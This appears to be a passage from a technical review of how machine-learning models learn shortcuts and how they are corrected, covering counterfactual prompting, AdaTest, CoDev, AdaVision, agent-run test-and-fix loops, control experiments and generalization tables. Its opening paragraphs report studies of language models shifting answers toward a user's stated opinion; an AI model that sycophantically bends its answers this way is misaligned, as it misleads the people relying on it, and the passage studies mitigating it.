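*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) describes an earlier method that makes a single edit to remove the cue. Llama 2 70B rewrites a question without the user's opinion, then answers the rewritten version. On 200 trivia questions that came with an opinion, this raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% for questions that never had one. Asking for an unbiased answer without rewriting the question gave 71.7%.

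The model must not see the original text. When Weston and Sukhbaatar supplied the original question alongside the rewritten one, accuracy was only 74.5%. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found the same problem with decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Compared with GPT-4.1's answers when the text didn't mention race or gender, including them moved the log-odds of a "yes" by 3.85 on average. Asking the model to answer as if it didn't know them increased the difference to 9.24, although it reduced some of the systematic differences between groups. When the model was shown a redacted version in the same conversation, the difference was still 7.25. Sending the redacted text to a fresh copy of the model removes the difference by construction.

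A model may imagine the opposite cue better when it has examples to follow. Bhalla and Gligorić (*SWAY*, 2026) gave models ten worked examples that considered what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. Their measure compares how often a model gives an answer when the user argues for it with how often it does so when the user argues against it. The score is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, so a score of 1 means the answer is ten times as common with the user's support. Like the logit shift, the measure needs no labels. For Claude Opus 4.6 on debate questions with confidently stated opinions, the examples reduced the score from 1.40 to 0.02. But a model that always answered "no" would also score 0, so the result doesn't show that the answers matched those the model would give if the user stated no opinion.

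Out-of-context prompting replaces the cue with random values. In *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, Cotta and Maddison (2024) had a model rewrite a text to hide an attribute such as gender, then insert a randomly chosen value and predict the label. The model repeated this three times and took a majority vote. They measured bias as the largest difference between attribute values in how often the model predicted the positive label, usually among texts with the same true label. The method reduced bias in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model, while the best of the other prompts did so in 14. Out-of-context prompting changed the F1 score by no more than 0.05 on average.

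Drawing values at random and taking a vote are both less reliable than averaging probabilities over every value. With two values and three draws, all three draws are the same a quarter of the time. When the shortcut is strong, voting also discards the remaining evidence. In the paralegal example, each vote would be "paralegal" for a woman and "attorney" for a man, so the outcome would depend on which gender was drawn more often. Averaging the probabilities over both genders would give 0.52 every time. Matton and colleagues replaced the vote with an average of probabilities when they tested out-of-context prompting on the models without fine-tuning. This version had an AUROC of 0.552 on math and 0.777 on occupation, slightly below the plain average over all values on both tasks.

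### Imperfect edits and extra calls

These methods fail if the edited text still reveals the original value. Christian and Mazor told models to ignore race and gender, then let them write their own redacted prompts. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of these prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did so in 78%. Matton and colleagues edited the biographies more carefully, using Claude Opus to change names, pronouns, titles and even names inside email addresses, and Claude Sonnet to check each edit. Automatic checks then rejected texts that, for instance, had become much shorter or longer.

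Their test may still make editing look easier than it is. They kept only the paralegal biographies that the editor could successfully rewrite as a man's, as a woman's and without gender. Reversing the shortcut also required changing the gender in at least 456 of the 582 test biographies, so most of the test texts had already been through the same kind of editor.

Editors also make changes that nobody requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how attributes of a language model's answer affect the score a reward model gives it. They found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when asked to change only one attribute, so comparing an original with its rewrite mixed the effect of the attribute with that of the corrections. They therefore rewrote each text twice, changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compared the two rewrites. A developer who averages predictions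 could likewise average over the two rewrites, so that every version has passed through the editor. This helps only if the editor makes the same unrequested changes in both directions.

Small errors in the counterfactuals have a limited effect if the model responds smoothly to its input. In their fairness setting, Zhou and colleagues proved that if each counterfactual is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the correct one, and the prediction changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the attribute's remaining effect is at most $L\varepsilon$. However, a model that relies on gender may respond strongly to a change as small as a single leftover pronoun.

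The extra calls add cost and delay. Three rounds of out-of-context prompting take nine calls per input, and Cotta and Maddison used one round with GPT-4-turbo because of the price. The number of versions also multiplies with each added shortcut, so two shortcuts with three values each require nine versions of every input. Rewriting can be cheap when speed doesn't matter. For example, Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 movie reviews twice.

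The developer also has to know the shortcut and its values in advance, which is harder for something like writing style than for three fixed opinions. Calculating the likelihood weights requires the model's probability for the input text. Many commercial services don't provide this, so their users would have to rely on the plain average.

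## Test-and-fix loops between people and language models

Most of the corrections covered so far run only once. In Clarify, for example, a user describes a failure, the program retrains the classifier, and the process ends. But retraining can replace one shortcut with another. Suppose a sentiment model labels "I am an immigrant" as negative, and a developer adds 50 neutral sentences about immigration to the training data. The new model may over-correct and label every sentence about immigration as neutral, even angry ones. The fix can also be too narrow, and the model still mislabels "I have a work visa". The developer has to test the new model to find either problem, then describe and correct it. A later section covers a related effect in image models, where removing one shortcut can strengthen another.

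### AdaTest

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which has an inner loop for finding failures and an outer loop for fixing them. A test pairs an input with an expectation, for example that the model should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. Users group related tests into topics, such as immigration.

In the inner loop, GPT-3 receives about seven tests from one topic and typically writes 25 to 150 more. The program runs these through the target model and ranks them by how badly the model does. The user looks at the top few and keeps the valid ones, which serve as examples in later prompts. Some apparent failures are invalid because the expectation is wrong, such as the expectation that "I am tired of being silenced" is not negative.

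The search can start from tests that the model passes. One user began with "This is not good", which a commercial classifier gave no chance of being positive. The user kept suggestions that came closer to failing, including one about pizza (0.28 probability of being positive) and one about Thai escargot (0.6). The search eventually reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier rated positive with probability 0.94.

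In the outer loop, the developer fine-tunes the model on an equal mix of the collected tests and the original training data, then runs the inner loop again. The developer needs new tests because the model has trained on the old ones.

### One bug through two rounds

Ribeiro and Lundberg illustrate the outer loop with a RoBERTa sentiment model that labeled neutral statements such as "I am an undocumented new hire" as negative. The model passed these tests after being fine-tuned on them. The second search showed that it now labeled almost all statements about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban", which the testers counted as negative. Fine-tuning on both sets of tests corrected both errors. In the Microsoft blog post *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs*, the researchers caution that another shortcut could remain.

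A model for detecting duplicate questions went wrong in a similar way. It had to learn that "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable" ask the same thing. After training on such pairs, it also matched "more" and "less" phrases whose adjectives were unrelated, such as "more British" and "less American". The existing test suite had no topic for this exact error.

### User studies and held-out data

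Ten people with a background in machine learning tested a sentiment classifier and GPT-2. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool in which users write test templates. In another study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a moderation system would call toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they typed sentences themselves and watched the predictions change. Participants always used AdaTest second, so practice may have helped. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for at most a 2.5-fold improvement, which would still leave a fourfold advantage.

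Who chose the tests also mattered. Statements participants wrote for their own political side were about twice as likely to pass a check by others on that side as statements written by opponents role-playing that side.

Ribeiro and Lundberg corrected six topics in each of two tasks to measure the effect of fixing failures. The table compares models trained on AdaTest's tests with models trained on CheckList's templates. PAWS and DynaSent are harder data sets from other sources.

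| Test data | Original model | CheckList | AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, validation | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Duplicate questions, PAWS | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, validation | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, DynaSent | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

CheckList's data made the model 11.5 points worse on PAWS, although the validation scores after the two corrections were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at validation accuracy would have missed the drop.

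AdaTest's data also rarely broke other topics, meaning it seldom pushed their error rates from below 20% to above 20%. Part of the advantage may come from more varied sentences, but models trained only on tests from the first round also tended to break other topics, which suggests the later rounds helped. More data alone was not enough, since on duplicate questions thousands of labeled Polyjuice edits fixed two topics and broke one, while about 250 AdaTest tests fixed 11 and broke none.

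A company team also used AdaTest on a model that identifies tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already spent three months developing the model, including testing it with CheckList and adding examples from GPT-3. About four hours with AdaTest raised the F1 score on new data from 0.66 to 0.77. One fix over-corrected the model. After the team taught it that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task, it misclassified "the event will be attended by the dean". The next round corrected this error.

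### CoDev and interference between fixes

Later fixes can undo earlier ones. Suppose one user teaches a sentiment model that mentioning a religion is neutral, and another teaches it that "love" is positive. If the first user adds many neutral sentences about religion, the model may start labeling "I love Islam" as neutral. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, call this interference, and they designed CoDev to detect it. The conference version, *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, calls the method CoAlign.

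Each user teaches a concept, which is a set of inputs with a rule for labeling them. CoDev trains a small local model on that concept alone and a global model on the original data and all the concepts. GPT-3 then writes new sentences. The examples in its prompt are chosen with probability proportional to

$$|\hat{f}(x) - \hat{f}_i(x)|,$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the global model and $\hat{f}_i$ is the local model for concept $i$. The user labels new sentences on which the two models disagree. At least one of them must be wrong, so every label corrects something. Both models can also make the same mistake, so CoDev sometimes asks about sentences on which they agree.

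Khani and Ribeiro show how this works in a linear model with three features. The concept has one example, (1, 1, 0), and the original data has another, (0, 1, 1). Both have the value 2. Each model takes the smallest weights that fit its data:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{local}} = (1, 1, 0), \qquad \hat{\theta}_{\text{global}} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

The local model predicts 0 for the input (0, 0, 1), while the global model predicts 2/3. If the user answers 0, the global weights become (0, 2, 0), which fit all three examples. That answer shows that the third feature should have no weight, which neither original example had established.

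After adding each new concept, CoDev compares the updated global model with the local models for all earlier concepts, much as software engineers rerun old tests after changing a program. It requests more labels only where new disagreements appear.

In their main experiment, Khani and Ribeiro started from duplicate-question concepts that AdaTest had supposedly fixed. CoDev found about five more kinds of error in each. They then added a second concept to a model that had already learned one, and labeled 50 sentences on which the model's predictions before and after the addition differed.

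| Concept added | Broken, AdaTest | Broken, CoDev | Fixed, AdaTest | Fixed, CoDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A modifier changes what a question asks | 24 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| "Less X" means "more of the opposite of X" | 18 | 9 | 18 | 20 |

These counts don't give the overall rate of damage, because every sentence came from cases where the prediction had changed. CoDev also started from AdaTest's data and added more labels, so the extra data may explain part of its advantage.

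CoDev can also recover from misleading examples. In a test on product reviews, every initial review that mentioned "battery life" was positive and every one that mentioned "my skin" was negative. Collecting more reviews with this pattern lowered accuracy on the full range of such reviews from 82.6% to 80.7%, while CoDev raised it to 94.5% with the same number of labels. An accurate classifier supplied the labels in place of a person.

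When CoDev chose from existing sentences instead of generating new ones, it did little better than a standard method that requests labels for the inputs the model is least certain about. CoDev's average accuracy was 91.9%, against 91.6% for the standard method, on two language-inference concepts, and 88.2% against 87.9% on four kinds of product review.

### AdaVision

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) adapted the loop to images with a tool called AdaVision. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP to find matching pictures in a collection of five billion. The user marks each result as a pass, a failure or off-topic. The next search combines the vector of the description with those of up to three labeled images, usually failures. GPT-3 also suggests new descriptions based on topics where the tested model failed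 often.

Forty people with training in machine learning found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that searched by description alone. One classifier, ViT-H/14, associated kitchen countertops with microwaves and so mislabeled bananas on a countertop.

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images from 30 topics. They also tested it on 19 control topics to check for over-correction, since training on bananas in kitchens, for example, might make the model worse at recognizing actual microwaves. The table gives accuracy on new images.

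| Fine-tuning images | Topics to fix | Control topics | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 91.3% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary pictures of the same objects | 82.5% | 90.8% | 88.5% |
| Failure topics from AdaVision | 91.2% | 91.9% | 88.4% |

Ordinary pictures account for 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained, so just over half of the improvement didn't depend on finding the failures. The control topics cover only anticipated side effects. The researchers ran just one round of fine-tuning and didn't search the corrected model for new failures.

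### How people steer the search

AdaTest gives users little direct control over what GPT-3 writes. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) extended it into AdaTest++, which adds templates based on how six experts searched for failures and a box for requests such as "Write sentences about friendship". AdaTest++ also shows all topics in a tree with the numbers of passed and failed tests, and lets users mark a result "Not sure".

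Six industry practitioners each used the tool for half an hour to test either a sentiment model or a question-answering system. They found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. Users in the earlier AdaTest studies, who started with a set topic, found 0.6 to 2 per minute. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the new features helped.

Users tended to look for evidence that confirmed their suspicions. One asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but not for unbiased sentences about Mormons. Two others, who suspected the system couldn't do arithmetic, didn't save the questions it answered correctly. Training on the saved tests could therefore over-correct the model. For example, if all the saved sentences about immigration are neutral, the model learns that sentences about immigration are always neutral.

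Users chose "Not sure" when they couldn't decide on the right label, for example, whether a sentence about a single mother working to support her children should count as positive. Retraining can't resolve such cases until someone decides what the task requires.

### Loops run by agents

Newer systems automate much of this work. In *SENTINEL* (2026), one model identifies recurring errors in an agent's failed attempts, and another writes new tasks that target them. The agent trains on these tasks by reinforcement learning, and the cycle repeats. *ProbeAgent* (2026) checks explanations of an agent's failures by turning them into new executable tests.

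In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) designed their training data to limit over-correction. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorts a deployed model's failures into types and writes a corrected example for each difficult case. It pairs that example with a similar input that needs a different answer, such as a neutral statement about immigration with a complaint about immigration policy. The training data also includes some of the model's earlier training data.

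The agent accepts the retrained model only if no more than two previously correct answers in a separate test set have become wrong. On seven sets of synthetic usage logs, this process improved or preserved performance every time, while simple retraining lost up to 43 points. The check can detect new errors only on the kinds of input in the test set, so if the set has no complaints about immigration, a model that labels them all neutral could still pass.

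*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) guards against looking only for confirming evidence by having an agent state each suspected cause as a prediction and commit to a statistical test before running it. The result can support the cause, refute it or be inconclusive. The agent tries changes to the prompt before more invasive repairs, and can reserve separate data for comparing the best repair with the unchanged model. It then tests an accepted version for new failures and also compares it with the original model, because small losses can add up. Performance improved in all 12 combinations of model family and data type, by 5.8 points on average.

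People still make some decisions. EvalRx starts from examples with known correct answers and requires human approval for fine-tuning. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an agent that traced software tool-use errors to training data dominated by one format. The agent proposed adding other formats, and human experts reviewed the diagnosis before approving a training run of 939 GPU hours. People may also only need to confirm that errors belong together. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 such labels out of 12,504 were enough to identify one group of comments with 85.8% accuracy, though the method doesn't correct the errors.

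### When to stop

Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped when new failures became hard to find, after an average of 2.8 rounds for duplicate questions and 3.8 for sentiment. CoDev found further errors, which suggests that they stopped too early. CoDev stops when a round of generated sentences produces no new disagreements between its local and global models, although both models could still make the same error. In a pilot study with four people, the disagreements that remained after five to seven rounds were over sentences that the users couldn't label.

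The number of rounds also depends on how broadly someone describes each failure. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) discuss a self-driving system that hit a parked fire truck in 2023 and was involved in a crash with a parked school bus in 2025. They infer that the developer had corrected the failure for fire trucks only. A description such as "public service vehicles stopped in traffic near pedestrians" would have covered both.

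They calculate the difference for a model with $n$ separate problems, each equally likely to come up in any round. If a correction succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of rounds until all are fixed is

$$\frac{n}{p}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With 100 failures and corrections that always work, fixing the failures one at a time takes about 519 rounds on average. If the failures fall into ten equal groups and each attempt to fix a whole group succeeds half the time, the average is about 59. When failures are fixed one at a time, the last one takes 100 rounds on average to appear, so a long run without new errors doesn't mean that none remain. The formula leaves out fixes that undo earlier ones, which would raise both totals.

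## Testing whether a correction removed the shortcut

Worst-group accuracy can rise after a correction even if the description did nothing. A developer who retrains a bird classifier using the word "forest" usually changes other things, such as the training settings, the balance between classes or the amount of data. Any of these could help the classifier recognize waterbirds on land. The developer can test what the word contributed with an irrelevant-description control, which repeats the whole correction with a wrong or unrelated description.

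### Random attention targets

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this kind of control on models that answer questions about images. Such models often guess from the question alone. For example, if "no" is the more common answer in training, a model can do well on yes/no questions by answering "no". VQA-CPv2 is a data set with different answer frequencies in training and testing, so this shortcut fails on its test set.

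HINT and SCR, the two methods tested, train a model to be more sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. HINT takes these regions from maps of human attention. SCR takes them from people's written explanations, so it is similar to correcting a model from a description.

In the control runs, each region's relevance score $S$ became $1 - S$, so the model learned to use the regions people considered irrelevant. Other runs used random scores. The table shows test accuracy on VQA-CPv2, averaged over five runs.

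| Regions the model learned to use | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No attention training | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The choice of regions made no significant difference. On about 90% of questions, a model trained on relevant regions and one trained on irrelevant or random regions were also either both right or both wrong.

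Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization. The extra loss keeps the model from fitting the training answers closely, so it learns less about which answers are common. With HINT, training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On VQAv2, where answer frequencies are the same in training and testing, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

Most of HINT's gain on VQA-CPv2 came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. On number questions, which depend heavily on the image, it rose only from 12.0% to 13.8%. The researchers then tried a loss that uses no attention targets and pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, toward zero. Accuracy still reached 48.9% when they applied this loss to 1% of the training data.

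On questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, SCR reached 48.0% with relevant regions and 45.1% with random ones. Random regions did better on yes/no questions, which made the overall accuracies similar. It is therefore worth comparing a correction with its control on each type of input.

Later work is more favorable to attention training. *VisFIS* (2022) combines several training objectives and reports that its accuracy gain does not occur with random targets. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier tests wrongly assumed that the image features contained the relevant information. When they corrected for this, the methods worked much better. Petryk and colleagues' experiment with GALS is also hard to explain by regularization alone, because changing the prompts from birds to landscapes steered the network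 toward classifying backgrounds.

### Heat maps and accuracy

A heat map that highlights the right region doesn't guarantee good predictions either. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers trained to detect an enlarged heart or pneumonia in chest X-rays. For the heart task, 90% of the ill patients in the training data came from one X-ray collection, while 90% of those in the test data came from another. For pneumonia, the shortcut was whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, and its link to the disease was also reversed in the test data.

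Each image had a mask marking the relevant region. GradMask and the method of Ross and colleagues penalize gradients outside the mask. ActDiff trains the network to represent an image the same way when the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. A control network was simply trained on the shuffled images. The table shows AUROC on ordinary test images and how much the most influential pixels overlapped the mask, where 1 is a perfect match.

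| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' method | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia task, GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. ActDiff had the best AUROC, with slightly less overlap than standard training. On the heart task, both methods improved AUROC and overlap, but training on shuffled images gave the highest AUROC without improving overlap.

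Viviano and colleagues caution that their data sets were small and had large shifts, and that a shortcut can also lie inside the mask. AUROC and overlap did rise together in an artificial task where the shortcut was a separate mark in a corner, so heat maps may be more informative when the shortcut occupies a separate part of the image.

### Simple balancing as a baseline

A correction should also do better than simple methods that need no description. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of settings for each training method and ran each one five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy. CivilComments is a set of online comments labeled as toxic or not, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

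| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Classes weighted equally | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Equal groups, by discarding data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Discarding data worked about as well as group DRO on three of the four data sets, although it left only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains this theoretically for max-margin linear classifiers, showing that balancing can help when the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common.

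MNLI is the exception. Its shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which appears in only 7% of the examples. Equalizing the groups discards about 96% of the data to remove a fairly weak shortcut.

These baselines make the gains from descriptions look smaller. Kim and colleagues gained 28 points on Waterbirds, but their result is only about 5 points above the well-tuned standard training in the table. This comparison is rough because the training setups differ. Kim and colleagues also list results for CNC, which infers groups without using text. CNC reached 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, about 2 points below their own method on each.

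### Group labels used for tuning

All the results in the last table used group labels from the validation set to choose the settings and the stopping point. When Idrissi and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

These labels mattered more for tuning than for training. Standard training tuned with group labels averaged 73.5% across the four data sets, while group DRO tuned without them averaged 65.6%, even though it had a group label for every training example.

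A method that infers its training groups from a description but uses true group labels for tuning may work largely because of the true labels. Bias-to-Text's results have this problem. Correction methods commonly depend on group labels, including all but one of those compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). A fairer test would also use inferred labels for tuning and keep the true ones for the final evaluation.

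### Controls for the description

Three control runs help isolate what the description contributed. Each uses the same tuning effort as the real correction.

| Control run | What a similar gain would mean |
|---|---|
| Same correction, unrelated description | The gain doesn't depend on what the description says |
| Random groups of the same sizes | Extra weight on any small subset works as well |
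| Same amount of new data, chosen without the description | The gain comes from having more data |

The unrelated description should match about as many images as the real one, and those images should be about as difficult for the model. Otherwise the real description may perform better only because it puts more weight on difficult images. Earlier examples of such controls include the inoculation prompts about shoe size and the low-scoring keywords added to CLIP prompts.

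Reweighting a random group shows the effect of reweighting without the description. If 25 of 500 waterbirds are on land, a random group of 25 contains 1.25 of them on average, so giving that group half the total weight still leaves about 95% of the weight on birds with the usual background. If worst-group accuracy rises anyway, something other than the description must be responsible. Repeating the test with several random groups is best, since a single group could include more land images by chance.

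The third control matters when a correction adds data. In the AdaVision experiment, for instance, ordinary pictures of the same objects produced more than half of the gain.

A good control removes the proposed cause of an improvement but keeps the intervention's side effects. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example, though it studies memorization rather than shortcuts. Its method measures memorization by how well a network can learn random labels, and penalizes the network for learning them. In the control, the labels changed on every pass, so the network couldn't memorize them, but the penalty's other effects remained. Test accuracy no longer improved, which supports the claim that the original gain came from less memorization.

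A developer can also compare the accuracy gain on images where the described shortcut fails with gains on images changed in unrelated ways. Suppose a correction raises accuracy on waterbirds on land by 20 points, from 60% to 80%, and accuracy on blurred or dark photographs by 18 points. Only 2 points of the gain are specific to the described shortcut. If the test set has 400 waterbirds on land, the standard error of the 80% figure is also 2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

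The 18-point gain is still useful, but the developer may be able to get it with less work by leaving out the description. The gain also doesn't prove that the description was useless, since a model that relies more on the bird itself might also do better on blurred photographs. Running the correction with an unrelated description would help determine whether the real one mattered. If waterbirds on land still gain 18 points, the real description added only 2 points.

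### Changing only the shortcut

A more direct test is to edit the shortcut, keep everything else the same and measure how much the prediction changes. Matton and colleagues' logit shift measures this without labels. If the correction worked, the shift should be smaller afterward.

A smaller shift can also mean the model has become less confident about everything. Suppose changing the background moves the log-odds by 3 before the correction and 1.5 after it. If changing the bird moved them by 4 before and 2 after, both effects have halved, so relative to the bird, the model relies on the background as much as before. Edits to the core feature are therefore a useful comparison.

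The developer should also test the model on tasks where the feature is relevant. A language model trained to ignore ambiance when rating food should still be able to say whether a review mentions candlelight. Murty and colleagues checked that a patch left predictions unchanged on inputs it didn't cover.

Worst-group accuracy alone can miss side effects in other groups. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simplified linear model to study corrections that train on edited inputs, such as images with a new background. As the edits covered more shortcuts, worst-group accuracy never fell, but accuracy in individual groups sometimes did. Developers should therefore compare every group's accuracy before and after the correction.

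### Using CLIP to define the test groups

If the same model defines the groups for training and testing, its mistakes affect both. In the ImageNet study, Lee and colleagues used CLIP's similarity scores between images and phrases such as "car" both to form the training groups and to pick out the harder test images. If CLIP wrongly matched an image to "car", the test counted it as an image of a door on a car.

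The classifier was also a linear layer on top of the same CLIP model. Suppose the layer receives the same vector $x$ that CLIP uses for the comparison, and both $x$ and the phrase vector $e_T$ have length 1. If $w$ holds the weights for "sliding door", adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the phrase vector gives

$$(w + \alpha e_T) \cdot x = w \cdot x + \alpha\,\text{sim}(x, T).$$

A positive $\alpha$ raises the "sliding door" score most for the images with the highest CLIP similarity to "car", which are the test's hard images. Accuracy on them could therefore rise because the classifier labels more pictures of cars as sliding doors, even if it gets no better at recognizing doors on cars.

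The results are consistent with this but don't show whether it happened. The 31 classes have 1,550 validation images, so a 7.6-point gain on the harder images is probably fewer than 120 images. The 0.2-point drop on all 50,000 validation images is about 100 images, so the classifier may have lost more correct answers elsewhere than it gained on the harder images.

A better test would use new images and have people decide which ones show the feature. The Waterbirds and CelebA results don't have this problem because those data sets come with separate group labels.

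### Information that is present but not used

Some tests check whether the shortcut can still be detected in a model's internal vectors, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. If a vector has one coordinate for the bird and one for the background, a probe can read the background from the second coordinate even when the output layer gives that coordinate no weight.

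Some corrections also target the shortcut's presence in a model's internal vectors instead of the model's use of it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes two such methods, CDAN and CMMD, which penalize a model if the shortcut can be predicted from those vectors. The penalty may remove harmless information, and a shortcut that one kind of probe can't detect might still affect the output.

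A probe can also predict the shortcut from the core feature. In a data set where 95% of birds have their usual background, a probe could predict the background correctly 95% of the time from a vector that contained only the type of bird. Testing the probe within one class avoids this, because the type of bird is then the same in every image.

### Comparing keywords before and after training

Kim and colleagues' keywords can also be used to check whether the remaining errors still fit the original description. After group DRO, the CLIP scores of "seagull", "forest" and "beach" fell ("beach" from 2.45 to 1.15), but all three were still above the cutoff of 1.0, as was the score of "woods". "Bamboo" disappeared from the list.

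However, this comparison used an existing group DRO model trained with true group labels. The results show that keyword scores can detect a change in the errors, but not that labels inferred from keywords caused a similar change.

The score also reflects what the errors have in common, regardless of how many there are. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on waterbirds, 80 of them in forests. If a correction leaves 10 errors, 8 of them in forests, the score for "forest" will hardly change, though 90% of the forest errors are gone. If the correction instead leaves all 80 forest errors and adds 100 errors elsewhere, the score will fall although nothing has improved. The check is therefore useful only alongside the number of errors in each group.

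## Generalization beyond the described failure

A correction can work on the examples used to develop it and still fail on new forms of the same shortcut. It can also leave other shortcuts in place, make one of them more harmful, or change answers that were already right.

### New instances of the same shortcut

In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), an image classifier learned to rely on a patch added to images. Adding the patch to 9,000 test images changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for a clean version of the classifier. Training on counterexamples lowered the share of changed predictions to about 10%. A matched control without the patch lowered it by only about 9 points, so most of the improvement came from the counterexamples' content. The correction carried over to new images, but the patch was the same each time.

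Natural shortcuts vary more. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often a factory's name. Models treated watermarks as a sign of cartons even when the wording was different. Adding a watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 25.4 points. Retraining its last layer on images with randomly added watermarks reduced the drop to 5.8 points, so some of the reliance remained.

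A description written for one data set may also apply to another. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied models that rank images by how well they fit a word. They captioned the images and compared how often each item appeared in the top-ranked images with how often it appeared in the whole set. For the query "person", they could check 15 associations from one set of faces on a second set, and 14 had the same direction there. But some were much weaker. One CLIP model over-represented shirts by 6.1 percentage points on the first set and 0.4 on the second.

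### Features the description leaves out

A perfect correction makes the prediction independent of the named feature. If $x_s$ is input $x$ with that feature set to the value $s$, then

$$f(x_s) = f(x_{s'}) \quad \text{for all values } s, s'.$$

The equation doesn't restrict any other feature, so the model can still use whatever else predicts the label, including cues that nobody has noticed or can describe.

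Removing one feature can make a related one more useful. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of bird photographs, and the presence or absence of reeds matches the background in 90%. To a model that already uses the background, the reeds add no information about the bird. If a developer replaces the backgrounds at random but leaves the reeds in the foreground, the reeds still match the label in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of images. A model retrained on these images may therefore learn to use the reeds.

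Balancing the groups would avoid this problem, because if waterbirds and landbirds appear on water equally often, they also appear among reeds equally often. A correction that reweights whole images can therefore also reduce reliance on a feature the description omits, but only if that feature depends on the described one and not separately on the label.

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars data set to study two shortcuts, the background and an added object, that are each tied to the label separately. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background with another object to its right. Urban cars, such as sedans, mostly appear in places like alleys with objects like fire hydrants, while country cars, such as trucks, mostly appear on forest roads with animals like cows. Each shortcut matches the label in 95% of the training images, so neither matches it in only 0.25%.

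The table shows how many points accuracy drops when the background, the object or both are unusual, compared with accuracy on data with the training proportions.

| Method | Shortcut labels | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
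| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
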